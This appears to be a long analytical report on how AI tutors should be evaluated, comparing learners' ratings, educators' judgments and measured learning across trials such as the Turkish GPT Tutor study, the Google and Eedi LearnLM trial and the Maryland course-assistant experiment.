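GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%, compared with the textbook group. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and had no detectable effect on exam scores. Bastani and colleagues think students relied on GPT Base instead of working through the problems themselves, since they most often copied in the question or asked for the answer. GPT Base was right only about half the time, but its wrong answers explained little of the drop in exam scores.

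Students filled in the survey at the end of each session, after the unaided exam. Those who had used GPT Base did not notice that they had done worse, and those who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done better when they had not. So taking the exam didn't correct these misjudgments, at least before students saw their marks. The survey also asked how much students had learned, and neither AI group's answers differed significantly from the textbook group's. The estimated difference for GPT Base was slightly negative, and too imprecise to rule out that students had sensed some of the loss.

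The ratings were more reliable for comparing the two AI tutors with each other. Students using GPT Tutor rated their exam performance and the practice session more highly than students using GPT Base did, and they also did better in the exam. Students overestimated both tutors but apparently ranked them correctly. A developer choosing between the two by popularity would have picked the less harmful one, but would have been wrong to conclude that it worked better than a textbook.

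GPT Tutor gave hints but also had the correct solutions, so students saw fewer errors and got far more practice problems right. The ranking may have been partly luck, because students may have liked the tutor for those reasons rather than for making them think. To test whether learners value hints, researchers would need to compare two equally accurate tutors, only one of which gives hints.

### Learning to question or learning to prompt

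In *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?*, Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned students on a graduate robotics course in Switzerland to one of two AI tutors for three programming labs over six weeks. Both tutors ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 and had the same course materials. The Socratic tutor answered requests with questions about the student's reasoning. The prompt-refinement tutor checked whether a request was clear and showed an intention to learn. If not, it suggested two better versions, and it responded once the request was good enough.

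Students with the Socratic tutor completed less of the first lab, by about 0.8 standard deviations, but they caught up in the next two. Learning gains were similar in the first two labs. In the third, which 66 students attended, the Socratic group improved by 0.72 standard deviations more than the other group from pre-test to post-test.

The Socratic group started the third lab 0.52 standard deviations behind and finished only about 0.2 ahead, so some of its gain may reflect an unusually low first score. The two tests also used partly different kinds of question, which makes the gain harder to interpret.

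Afterwards, the students spent three weeks on a team project, with optional access to a chatbot that answered freely. Of the students who used it, 13 of the 29 from the Socratic group (45%) mainly wrote detailed requests aimed at understanding, compared with 4 of the 23 from the prompt-refinement group (17%). The prompt-refinement group more often sent vague requests to fix errors. Teams with more students who sought understanding did better in an oral exam than teams with more who sought fixes. But the study doesn't show that using the Socratic tutor raised a team's exam result, and the chatbot figures cover only students who chose to use it.

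Students nevertheless preferred the prompt-refinement tutor. They rated it about half a standard deviation higher for helping them learn, and slightly more than that for helping them write useful prompts. They also rated it more effective for solving the task, but that difference was not quite statistically significant. The prompt-writing rating is the most surprising, given what the students did in the project. One reason may be that the tutor made it easy to produce good prompts without thinking about them. In the third lab, students pasted in 17 of its 35 suggested prompts unchanged.

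The students had some reason to consider the Socratic tutor less efficient, since it had slowed them down in the first lab. Its benefits came later, so an early rating would have missed them.

### What learners are well placed to judge

Learners know whether a reply answered the question they had in mind, but the experts in the Michigan study often could not tell. Learners can also report whether the pace felt rushed or the tone patronising, while the educators in Google's first evaluation barely agreed on whether a tutor had responded to a learner's motivation.

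Learners' reports of confusion are also useful, since "I'm lost" is good evidence that an explanation hasn't worked so far. "I understand" is weaker evidence that it has, because a pupil with a misconception, like the one who confidently writes 3x − 4, may not feel confused at all.

Learners can also say whether they expect to come back, though a record of whether they did is better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one tutor produces 5 points of learning per session and a pupil stops after two sessions, while another produces 3 points per session and the pupil stays for four. The second tutor has taught more, 12 points against 10. But students will return to a tutor that does their homework. In the Turkish trial, students in both AI groups, including those whose exam performance GPT had worsened, were willing to give up more exam time for access to it than students in the textbook group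 were.

### When ratings and learning agree

Demanding teaching doesn't always feel worse. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* repeated the Harvard comparison with medical students, who felt they had learned more in the active sessions. The paper suggests that students at this stage may be better at judging their own learning. But students with weaker academic records had the same preference as those with stronger ones, so the subject or the design of the sessions may matter more than ability.

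Students in another Harvard physics course were positive about an AI tutor that taught them more. KQED's *An AI tutor helped Harvard students learn more physics in less time* describes a trial with fewer than 200 students in autumn 2023. Students who used the tutor in their rooms learned more than twice as much as they did in their usual class, and they felt more engaged and motivated. The tutor also took less time, so they had no extra effort to object to.

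The wording of the question put to learners also matters. Allen and Baughman (2016), in *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*, compared two versions of a statistics workshop. Students either took part in an experiment and analysed their own data, or heard about the experiment and analysed data they were given. The 39 who responded showed more knowledge and confidence after the active version but did not rate it more highly. A developer who asked only about satisfaction would have missed the improvement. Asking learners whether they could solve a similar problem alone seems more promising, although the Turkish students' optimism shows that their answers still need checking against a test.

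### How far can a rating replace a test?

Learners' ratings are most likely to track learning when two tutors require the same amount of work. If both give a hint and learners find one hint clearer or closer to their problem, that hint probably teaches more. Ratings are least reliable when one tutor requires more effort than the other, as when one gives a hint and the other gives a full solution. A developer can therefore use ratings to improve the hints but shouldn't use them alone to decide how often the tutor gives a hint instead of a solution.

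Low ratings are still worth investigating, since they may reveal confusion or an unanswered question that no educator noticed. A high rating needs other evidence to support it before anyone treats it as proof of learning. The learners' errors don't show that educators would have chosen better, because none of these comparisons asked educators to predict which teaching would work.

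## How well do educators recognise tutoring that works?

The Harvard students preferred the physics class in which they learned less. That is a reason to rely on teachers instead only if teachers would have chosen better. Researchers have tested educators' judgement by asking them to identify effective teaching or predict what students will find hard, then comparing their answers with test results.

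### Picking out effective teachers on video

In *Do we know a successful teacher when we see one?*, Strong, Gargani and Hacifazlioglu (2011) ran three experiments in which judges watched videos of maths lessons and tried to tell effective teachers from ineffective ones. The researchers already knew which teachers were effective from their value-added scores, which compare pupils' actual improvement in tests with their expected improvement.

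*Can we identify a successful teacher better, faster, and cheaper?* (Gargani and Strong, 2014), a later paper by two of the same researchers, describes the videos. The first experiment used seven teachers from a California school district, and the other two used eight from Tennessee. Four of the eight had scored at least half a standard deviation above their district's average three years running, and the other four at least half a standard deviation below it. A gap this large should have made the two groups fairly easy to distinguish.

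The judges did no better than chance in any of the three experiments, even the third, where trained observers used an established scoring system. Coe (2014) notes in *Classroom observation* that experienced teachers and head teachers got fewer than half right in the other two, which used untrained observers. Primary school children also took part in the first experiment and, according to a teacher educator's notes on the paper, were more accurate than any of the adults, though still not very accurate.

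The judges largely agreed about which teachers were effective, and they seem to have relied on how engaged the pupils looked. Coe lists engagement, busy pupils, a calm classroom and correct answers from some of the class among the signs that can be present when nobody is learning anything. Someone who reads a tutoring transcript can likewise mistake a pupil's cheerful replies and right answer for learning.

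Seven or eight teachers is a small sample. If one ineffective teacher happened to give a lively lesson, most judges would misjudge that teacher, and recruiting more judges wouldn't help. The experiments therefore can't show that teachers are generally no better than chance at recognising effective teaching, but they show that judges can agree and still be wrong.

When a benchmark relies on a majority vote, its reliability depends on how accurate the educators are and whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose each educator picks the better of two tutors 60% of the time. If nine educators make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right 73% of the time. If all nine rely on the same sometimes misleading sign, they will be right or wrong together, and the majority will be right only 60% of the time. If each educator is right only 45% of the time and their mistakes are independent,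 the majority will be right only 38% of the time.

Larger studies suggest that trained observers do slightly better than chance. The Gates Foundation's Measures of Effective Teaching project collected more than 20,000 videos of lessons and had trained raters score them. For primary school maths, Gargani and Strong report correlations of 0.12 to 0.34 between these scores and the lasting part of a teacher's effect on test results. If we apply the same formula as for student ratings, the higher-scoring of two teachers would be the more effective one 54% to 61% of the time. University students' ratings did about as well (54% to 64%) when teachers' effectiveness was measured by an exam in the same course. The settings are too different for a direct comparison, but these figures show no obvious advantage for educators.

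Gargani and Strong then developed a rubric to predict pupils' progress. They dropped criteria that had little relation to value-added scores and kept six, including the teacher's questioning, the clarity of explanations and how well pupils seemed to understand. In an early test, two undergraduates with no teaching experience used a longer version of the rubric and sorted six teachers without a mistake. The chance of doing this by luck was one in 15.

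The six-criterion version was given a harder test, on 27 teachers who had simply volunteered. Raters watched 20 minutes of one lesson by each teacher. A team of three placed 21 of the teachers (78%) on the correct side of the district average, and a team of six science teachers placed 19 correctly (70%). Guessing would get about half right. The researchers were testing their own rubric, and the correlation between the combined scores and value-added narrowly missed statistical significance. Still, the results suggest that knowing what to look for may matter more than teaching experience.

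### The expert blind spot

Knowing a subject well can make it harder to see what beginners find difficult. *Expert Blind Spot* (Nathan, Koedinger and Alibali, 2001) gives that name to experts' tendency to make assumptions about learning that conflict with how students perform. Its main example comes from algebra.

Ted, a waiter, multiplies his hourly wage by the 6 hours he worked, adds $66 in tips and finds that he earned $81.90. What is his hourly wage? A teacher could set the same problem without the story, by asking which number gives 81.90 when you multiply it by 6 and add 66, or by writing 6x + 66 = 81.90. All three versions have the same answer, 2.65.

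In *Teachers' and Researchers' Beliefs About the Development of Algebraic Reasoning*, Nathan and Koedinger (2000) asked 67 maths teachers to rank problems like these by how hard their students would find them. They compared the rankings with the results of two groups of high school students, 76 in one year and 171 in the next, who had taken or nearly finished a first algebra course.

| Version of the problem | Teachers' average ranking | Solved by first group | Solved by second group |
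|---|---|---|---|
| Story | Middle | 59% | 60% |
| Words without a story | Hardest | 54% | 48% |
| Equation | Easiest | 37% | 29% |

The teachers expected students to turn the words into an equation and then solve it, so being given the equation would save a step. But students in the first group seldom wrote an equation for the story. More than half the time they worked backwards, subtracting 66 from 81.90 to get 15.90 and dividing by 6. Informal methods, such as working backwards or trying out numbers, gave the right answer about 70% of the time, while manipulating symbols worked about half the time. Students left 30% of the equations blank.

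The teachers did correctly expect students to find it easier when the unknown was the result of a calculation, as in (81.90 − 66) / 6 = x. Their Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings match, was 0.61. If there are no ties, tau is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so 0.61 is equivalent to putting about 80% of pairs in the right order. Nathan and Koedinger also asked 35 researchers in maths education, the sort of people likely to write a rubric, and they too tended to think the algebra equation would be easier than the story.

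In the 2001 paper, Nathan and colleagues compared how teachers at different levels ranked six types of problem. Middle school teachers put 13 of the 15 possible pairs in the right order (tau = 0.73). High school teachers, who had studied more maths, did no better than a random ranking (tau = 0).

Middle school teachers also teach younger pupils, and may know more about how beginners think. But *Expert blind spot among preservice teachers* (Nathan and Petrosino, 2003) found a similar pattern among 48 trainee teachers. Those with more advanced maths education were more likely to believe that students must master equations before they can solve story problems.

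Teachers may be right that students need equations eventually. The homework problem, 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5, has the unknown on both sides, so a pupil can't solve it by working backwards from a known number. But if an AI tutor tells a pupil who is stuck on Ted's wages to write an equation first, many high school teachers would call that scaffolding, though it replaces a problem that 59% of students solved with one that 37% solved. A subject expert can tell developers whether a reply is mathematically sound. To find out whether the reply makes the work easier, developers may do better to ask someone who teaches beginners, and to watch some beginners try it.

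### How specific should a hint be?

The high school teachers mostly shared a mistaken belief, but on other questions teachers disagree about the same reply. For *Partnering with AI*, Scholz, Singla and colleagues (2025) built a system that used OpenAI's GPT-4o to give feedback on programming exercises, and asked eight German secondary school teachers to assess it. The researchers invented the pupils' requests and code. Each teacher read up to 20 requests and said how they would respond before seeing and rating the AI's reply.

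The teachers found nearly all the replies technically correct and rated the replies' teaching quality 3.84 out of 5 on average. But individual teachers' averages ranged from 3.20 to 4.61. Part of that range may come from differences in the replies, because the teachers worked in three groups with different requests. Within the groups, disagreement about teaching quality was between 0.40 and 0.50 on a scale from 0 (full agreement) to 1 (maximum disagreement). Disagreement about whether the AI's reply was better than the teacher's own feedback was higher, at 0.55 to 0.75.

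Teachers disagreed about how specific a hint should be. Some thought it helpful for a reply to reveal a calculation missing from the pupil's code, while others thought this gave away too much. They also disagreed about whether "stack overflow", the error that occurs when a program calls itself too many times, was too technical a term for pupils.

More information might have settled some of these disputes. One teacher said that the right reply "totally depends on where you are in your lesson", which the invented requests didn't specify. But teachers also have different ideas of good teaching. Scholz and colleagues had interviewed one of the teachers when designing the system, and that teacher's methods had helped to shape its rules. The same teacher gave the highest average rating. With only eight teachers this could be a coincidence, but we would also expect it if educators prefer tutors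 that teach as they do. A developer who consults a few teachers on the design and then asks them to evaluate the system will probably get a flattering result.

### Judging a tutor from five turns

In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors*, 35 raters with teaching experience compared an AI tutor with human ones. The researchers paired two conversations about each of 210 school maths problems. In one, a person recruited online for their teaching experience tutored a simulated pupil. In the other, the tutor was a GPT-4 system with extra rules to prevent incorrect feedback. Each pair went to five raters, who saw only the first five turns of each conversation and didn't know that AI was involved.

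| Quality | AI tutor's share of votes, counting a tie as half | Clear difference? | Agreement between raters (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 56.5% | Yes | 0.25 |
| Scaffolding | 55.5% | Yes | 0.17 |
| Conciseness | 55.5% | Yes | 0.11 |
| Engagement | 52.5% | No | 0.22 |

The paper reports that 80% of raters preferred the AI tutor more often than the human tutors for empathy. But the AI tutor won just 56.5% of the votes, so most of these raters can only have had a mild preference.

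Some of the results are odd. Raters tended to find the AI tutor more concise even though its full conversations were usually longer. The AI tutor's advantage in scaffolding was also generally larger where the human tutors had labelled more of their messages as scaffolding when writing them. Perhaps the human tutors were bad at scaffolding, or perhaps their questions looked like delays to raters who couldn't see where the questions were leading.

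The raters also didn't see the pupil's original solution. They found the AI tutor more engaging than the human tutor when it began by saying which steps were right, but preferred the human when the AI started the problem afresh, perhaps because they thought it was ignoring the pupil's work. The AI started afresh only when no part of the pupil's solution matched one it had stored. The experts in the Michigan programming course had lacked similar information.

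The human tutors may not have been at their best either. They knew that the pupil was a computer program, which can't get discouraged, and their messages contained typos. The law professors who lost to AI had also written their answers quickly. The service that supplied the raters doesn't check their claims to have taught.

Raters who see only five turns can judge a tutor's tone, spot a mathematical error or see whether the tutor gives the answer away at once, but they can't tell whether a hint eventually worked or whether the tutor changed its approach when it didn't. In a subset of 45 problems, the human tutors told pupils something outright 40 times over the full conversations, while the AI tutor never did. Much of this probably happened after the five turns that raters saw. Had they seen everything, they might have liked the human tutors less for giving answers away, or more for helping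 the pupil make progress. Even a full transcript wouldn't have shown whether the tutoring worked, because the pupil was simulated and had nothing to learn.

### The Google and Eedi trial

Google and Eedi, a British maths platform, used educators' judgment in real lessons. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* describes their trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools in May and June 2025. By then, LearnLM was a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have since replaced.

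Pupils worked through short units of multiple-choice questions. When they got the first question in a unit wrong, they received help and tried it again. The researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to pre-written hints about the likely misconception and 74 to tutoring by text chat. For each chat, the platform randomly chose either a human tutor working alone or LearnLM with a human supervisor. The 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, did both jobs. As supervisors, they read each message LearnLM drafted, then approved, edited or replaced it before the pupil saw anything.

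| Help | Same question correct on second try | Any later question in the unit correct | First question on the next topic correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-written hint | 65.4% | 86.8% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 94.9% | 60.7% |
| Supervised LearnLM | 93.0% | 95.4% | 66.2% |

Both kinds of tutoring were clearly better than hints at helping pupils correct a mistake. On the next topic, supervised LearnLM was 5.5 percentage points ahead of human tutors, but the 95% interval is −1.4 to +12.4, so the true difference could be zero or slightly negative. The researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that LearnLM was really ahead. That may be a little high, because they seem to have treated repeated sessions with the same pupil as independent, although they did adjust for pupils' earlier performance. The next topic also came on the same day and built on the last one, so we can't infer much from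 this result about what pupils remembered later.

The tutors approved 76.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged or after editing only one or two characters, usually to remove an emoji. When they later reviewed their edits, they found five factual errors and nothing harmful.

Of the 926 edits, 44.3% adjusted the pace, usually to let a pupil move on. LearnLM was instructed to teach through questions and not to give the answer. In one case a pupil had the right answer, and LearnLM drafted a question asking why it was right. The tutor deleted the question and explained the step instead. One tutor described pupils' typical reaction to such questions as "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" Another said pupils got frustrated and lost interest, "so it was a case of overriding it".

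Many of these edits replaced a question with an explanation or skipped a check of the pupil's understanding, which counts as worse teaching under the usual tutoring rubric. But the tutors could see that the pupil was about to give up, and they used their authority as educators on the pupil's behalf, which raters who only read a transcript afterwards cannot do.

The trial doesn't show whether the tutors were right. Pupils saw only messages that a tutor had accepted, so the results are for LearnLM and its supervisor together, and nobody knows how LearnLM would have done alone. The researchers also didn't test whether pupils learned more from the edited messages than they would have from the original drafts. They could test this by randomly sending either the edit or the draft whenever a tutor wants to change the pace, as long as the draft is safe and correct. The pupil's next few answers would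 show whether letting them move on had reduced their learning.

The high approval rate may also include drafts that tutors thought were only adequate. When asked to name LearnLM's most useful feature, 82.4% of tutors chose supporting several pupils at once, and a tutor with three pupils waiting has a good reason to accept an adequate draft. But some tutors said that LearnLM's drafts included good questions they wouldn't have thought of, so educators can apparently recognise good teaching that differs from their own.

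The trial provides little evidence of what pupils thought. Only 27 answered the survey. Those who had tutoring rated its helpfulness 3.9 out of 5, and those who had hints rated them 3.6, a difference that could easily be chance. Tutored pupils could have had sessions with both LearnLM and human tutors, and nothing on the screen showed which was which, so their ratings can't show which they preferred.

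### When approval is evidence of learning

Educators' approval is most convincing when the quality they are judging is visible in the reply and they know enough to check it. The German teachers saw 60 replies and rated 55 fully correct and five partly correct, even though they argued about how much a hint should reveal. Educators are well placed to catch replies that contain a mathematical error or correct a mistake the pupil didn't make, and such replies are unlikely to teach much.

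Approval of a tutor's teaching method is weaker evidence. It deserves more weight if the educators teach similar learners, have seen how the learner responded, and use criteria that predicted progress in an earlier test. If none of these is true, a high score mainly shows that the tutor does what educators think tutors should do, and even unanimous approval may reflect only shared professional preferences. All five tutors whom Google and Eedi interviewed praised LearnLM's Socratic questions but also described pupils losing patience with them.

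Teachers' professional taste has some value, since much of it comes from years of watching pupils succeed and fail. But teachers rarely get to see how the same lesson would have gone if they had taught it differently. A high school teacher can believe throughout their career that equations are easier than story problems, because the textbook teaches equations first and students' struggles with equations seem to confirm that story problems must be harder still.

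## Can measured learning settle the disagreement?

Students can misjudge how much they have learned, and educators can agree with each other and still pick the wrong teacher. Instead of asking either group, a developer could randomly assign each learner to one of two tutors, have everyone take a later test without help, and keep the tutor whose learners did better.

An educator with a rubric can score a hint before any learner has read it, by comparing it with a standard of good teaching. The hint alone doesn't show how it will affect learning. That effect is the difference between what a learner can do after getting the hint and what the same learner could have done after some other help. Researchers never see both, so they compare groups of similar learners. A hint about multiplying out a bracket may deserve full marks and still have no effect, because the learner ignored it or already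 knew how to do it.

Measuring learning can overturn a rule that looks sensible. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports an experiment with 334 university students preparing for an exam. Some had only a textbook, some could use an AI tutor only after reading on their own, and some could use it throughout. Access to the tutor raised test scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and students with unrestricted access did better than those who had to read first. Requiring independent work before help resembles what England's standards for school products expect, and a panel of teachers might well have approved it.

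### Why developers seldom train on learning

Adak and colleagues' October 2026 survey sorts its 88 studies by the strongest claim about learners that each one supports:

| Strongest evidence | Studies |
|---|---|
| A component or reply works as intended | 12 |
| The teaching is of good quality | 49 |
| Learners behave differently or do better on a task | 17 |
| People learn more | 9 |
| People can transfer or retain what they learned | 1 |

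Adak and colleagues warn against reading these figures as failure rates, since many of the studies built simulated students or automatic judges and were not meant to teach anyone. But of the 34 studies that reported some outcome for a learner or a task, only ten measured human learning. The shortage is easing. SCALE Initiative's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a review from Stanford, counted 52 studies of cause and effect in November, up from 20 in March. Five of the new studies tested tools for pupils in American schools; the earlier review had found no such studies.

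One reason for the shortage is that trials need many learners. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two tutors, a trial needs roughly 16 / d² learners per tutor. That is 400 per tutor for a difference of 0.2 and 1,600 for 0.1, and many changes to a tutor will have smaller effects than that. The follow-up to the Google and Eedi trial, *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics*, plans to recruit 1,200 pupils and give them an independent standardised test.

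Learning is also hard to use as a training signal. A reward model scores each reply as the tutor writes it, whereas an exam gives one mark, weeks later, for everything in between. If a pupil had 20 replies from the tutor, the mark doesn't show which of them helped, or whether the pupil's teacher deserves the credit. Engineers call this the credit assignment problem. Adak and colleagues describe a trade-off between scores for single replies, which are easy to learn from but easy to exploit, and delayed outcomes, which are closer to learning but noisy, and which developers usually have to estimate with simulated students.

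One project used an exam to evaluate its method rather than to train it. Its system chose each student's next practice problem using signals from the student's conversations with an AI tutor. The researchers compared this with a fixed sequence of problems over five months in high schools. AEI's *AI works in education when it makes learning harder not easier* reports a gain of 0.15 standard deviations on a handwritten exam taken without AI, with beginners gaining most.

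### The Maryland trial

The University of Maryland wanted evidence before offering its Virtual Study Assistant to all 40,000 students, so its provost, Jennifer King Rice, asked education researchers to test it. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, released by Liu, Sweet and colleagues in October 2026, reports the result. The trial ran in autumn 2025 with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors, in subjects from English to biology. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then randomly chose 15 of the 30 to add the assistant to their classes.

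The assistant ran on GPT-4o and drew its answers from course materials the instructor had selected. Instructors could leave it in its default mode, which answered directly, or switch it to a tutor mode, which guided students towards the answer.

| Outcome | Effect of access, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Final grade, sections of the same course | −0.37 |
| Final grade, all courses | −0.29 (p < 0.10) |
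| Page views in the online course system, same course | −0.37 |
| Days active in the system, same course | −0.51 |
| Participation in the system, same course | −0.90 |

"Participation" covers discussion posts, quizzes and submitted assignments. If grades follow a bell curve, a fall of 0.37 standard deviations would take a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Homework scores were no better or were worse. The estimated loss in final grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to go to university.

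Liu and colleagues suggest that the tutor drew students away from activities that would have helped them. About 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, 11% involved practice or test preparation, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on the student's own work. Students who used the tutor were also more likely than other classmates to report asking their instructor fewer questions.

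### Could a tool that few students used lower the grades?

The education researcher Brendan Bartanen doubts it. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Bartanen (2026) points out that only about 15% of students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40% of those had a single session. Most courses had almost no use. Only two instructors finished the term in tutor mode, so few students had anything he would call tutoring. He would expect so little use to have no measurable effect, and he thinks readers could reasonably dismiss the large negative effects for that reason alone.

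A rough calculation supports him. If the whole effect on grades came from the 15% who used the tool, their grades must have fallen by about 2.5 standard deviations (0.37 / 0.15). That would move an average student to the bottom 1% of the class, in many cases after one conversation. The University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study* also reports that the findings held even for students who had access to the tool but never used it.

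Access to an assistant may have changed the classes in some other way. Instructors might have moved activities offline or answered fewer questions. Students also had private AI tools, as Palmer (2026) notes in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, and they might have taken the official tool as permission to use them. Liu and colleagues say that any interpretation must allow for the wider AI environment.

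Or the two sets of classes may have differed for reasons unrelated to AI. Randomising 30 instructors is a much weaker safeguard than randomising 2,379 students, because everyone in a class shares an instructor. Suppose instructors account for 10% of the variation in grades, an invented figure. With about 79 students each, the trial then carries as much information as

2,379 / (1 + 78 × 0.10) ≈ 270

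independent students, and chance alone could produce a difference of about 0.24 standard deviations in either direction. Comparing instructors within the same course reduces this error, but some of those comparisons involve just two people. An instructor who marks strictly or sets few online quizzes would lower the grades or the participation figures with or without an assistant.

Rice, the official who commissioned the study and co-authored it, told Palmer, "We don't have clear findings from the study." The university is still holding back the wider launch. The trial provides little evidence about a tutor that gives hints, and stronger evidence that students may ignore a tutor that nobody builds into their course. Adak and colleagues describe a similar result for Khan Academy's tutor, Khanmigo, where long-term access didn't automatically lead to much real tutoring.

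The trial also shows that measuring learning doesn't remove educators' judgment. Its main outcome was a grade, which each instructor decided.

### The same researcher's middle-school study

Liu released a more encouraging study in the same month. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes how 6,000 middle-school pupils in Deer Valley, Arizona, used Goblins, a maths practice site with an AI tutor. Teachers chose the problems. Pupils could type, draw on a virtual whiteboard or talk to a cartoon version of their teacher, in English, Spanish or six other languages.

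Pupils who solved at least two problems a week on Goblins scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on the state's year-end test than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. About half of the 6,000 pupils solved that many, far more than the 5% or so who typically use educational software as its makers recommend. Only 6% spent half an hour a week on Goblins, though.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies made different comparisons. The Maryland study compared classes that had access to an AI tutor with classes that didn't. The Arizona study compared keen users with everyone else, and keen users may have been more motivated to begin with, so it can't show that Goblins caused the gain. The studies differ most clearly in student use, and teachers' assignments are a plausible reason. SCALE Initiative's *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith* concludes that the effect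 of an AI tutor depends as much on how teachers or parents integrate it as on the software.

### AI tutors against human tutors in maths

On 1 December 2026, Tes's *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* reported a study from Cambridge University Press & Assessment, which publishes textbooks and sets exams. The organisation's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* describes teaching maths with AI as fast and largely accurate, but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. According to Tes, one AI tool struggled to give high-quality feedback, and the researchers called the evidence for AI tutors "lacking" while the government planned to offer them to disadvantaged students.

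An AI tutor can evidently be accurate and still teach less well than a human, so a benchmark of its algebra is not enough. But one-to-one human tuition is the most demanding comparison, and a pupil whose family can't pay for it needs to know whether the AI tutor is better than a textbook.

An experiment by Megan Ennion and Ros McLellan of the University of Cambridge, published in November, found that which tutor does better can depend on the outcome measured. Students aged 16 to 18 at an English sixth-form college attempted difficult maths questions in two 20-minute rounds. According to 东方财富网's *研究：AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师* (2026), a Chinese news report on the experiment, the researchers randomly assigned them Khan Academy's AI tutor, a human tutor or a search engine with its AI features switched off. Both kinds of tutor gave hints rather than answers. The AI tutor seemed to help students keep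 up their effort, but the human tutors did more to help them master the problems and reduce their stress.

Downes (2026), in *Human tutoring, generative AI tutoring and independent internet search*, suggests that people may be better at motivating and challenging students, or that machines may offer a different kind of support. A school that mainly wants pupils to persist could view these results more favourably than one that wants them to master the questions they are working on.

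### When the measures disagree

A larger trial shows that one experiment can give many different answers. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, randomly assigned more than 6,000 middle-school pupils in Tennessee to maths practice with or without an AI tutor that avoided giving answers. Separately, they assigned some pupils to a mastery rule, which required three correct answers in a row before moving on. A week later, all pupils took a short test on material they had practised and material they hadn't.

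In the first exercise, the mastery rule led pupils to complete 4.6 more questions and raised the share who got three in a row right by 28.7 percentage points. Despite that success, it produced no clear gain on the delayed test. The AI tutor looked worse during practice, since pupils completed about one question fewer and spent longer on each, though they recovered from mistakes in fewer attempts. Among pupils under the mastery rule, those with the AI tutor scored about three percentage points higher a week later on the first exercise's material, a borderline statistically significant result. They did no better on the matching material they hadn't practised.

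Invented numbers make the difficulty plainer. Suppose Tutor A shows pupils each step of an equation, while Tutor B gives hints:

| Measure | Tutor A | Tutor B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers during practice | 85% | 65% | A |
| Similar equations that day, without the tutor | 70% | 66% | A |
| Similar equations in an exam six weeks later | 45% | 55% | B |
| Word problems of a new kind (transfer) | 30% | 42% | B |
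| Course grade, with practice counting for 40% and the exam for 60% | 61% | 59% | A |
| Pupils who want to go on with maths | 80% | 60% | A |
| Pupils who start the next problem without asking for help | 35% | 60% | B |

No further data will show which tutor is better, because everyone can accept all seven rows and still disagree about which of them matter. Even the grade contains a decision of this kind. If w is the weight of practice, Tutor A produces the higher grade when

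85w + 45(1 − w) > 65w + 55(1 − w)

which is true whenever w is more than one third. A school that changed the weight of practice from 40% to 30% would reverse the verdict without any pupil learning more or less.

Which outcome matters most may depend on the learner's situation. An adult who needs to pass a licensing exam on Thursday has good reason to care about the same-day score. A 12-year-old with years of algebra ahead needs the knowledge to last, but will get little benefit from a better method if it makes them give up maths. Some researchers do measure motivation. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of GenAI Tutors on Student Learning* tested whether a tutor in a university marketing course affected students' interest, confidence or performance, and found no significant difference in any of them.

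Using averages also means choosing whose learning counts most. A tutor that raises the mean while first-generation students fall behind is a success or a failure depending on that choice. In *AI is exposing the limits of education's 'what works' obsession*, Leaton Gray (2026) argues that better evidence about interventions is not the same as overcoming disadvantage, and that after 15 years of building ways to test what works, England may have become very good at answering the wrong questions.

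Measurement can still settle a good deal of the disagreement. If Tutor B were ahead in every row, learners and educators would have little left to argue about.

### What is the learning for?

The educational philosopher Gert Biesta has argued since the late 2000s that talk of effective education leaves out what the education should be effective for. He distinguishes three purposes of education. Qualification gives people the knowledge and skills to do something. Socialisation brings them into existing communities and ways of doing things. Subjectification is their becoming independent people who can think and act for themselves, not only as members of those communities.

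Most of the measures in the table concern qualification. A pupil who solves 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5 alone has acquired a skill. Learning to justify each step in a way that other mathematicians accept, or to work on a problem with classmates, is closer to socialisation. A pupil who starts the next equation without help may only be carrying out a familiar procedure unsupervised, even if this looks like independence. Biesta's third purpose is more about whether pupils can question the task, decide what is worth knowing, or turn down a hint to try an idea of their own, though an evaluator using a rubric might record that refusal as poor engagement.

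These purposes can conflict. A tutor that corrects every mistake immediately may raise test scores but leave pupils few chances to decide anything for themselves. But the wider purposes can also become an excuse for a tutor that doesn't teach, and a pupil who never learns algebra has fewer choices later. Biesta's distinction doesn't establish how to weigh exam marks against independence, but it makes it harder to pretend that choosing exam marks as the measure was a technical decision.

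### Who sets the test?

Whoever writes the test decides much of the result in advance. Researchers evaluated the AI tutor that did well in Harvard's physics course with a short-term test they had written on the material it covered. Potkalitsky, in *What Are We Buying When We Buy an AI Tutor?*, reads the result as evidence for a carefully structured tutor matched to that test, not for AI tutors in general. The follow-up period matters as much. Tutor A does better on the day but worse six weeks later, so a developer who needs results quickly will tend to choose the same-day test, which favours tutors like A.

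Reporting a result in months of learning can make it look better than it is, because conversion rates differ. Accelerate, the nonprofit that commissioned the Goblins study, equated 0.11 standard deviations with about three extra months of learning. AEI cites estimates that equate 0.15 standard deviations with six to nine months, but at Accelerate's rate the same effect would be about four months.

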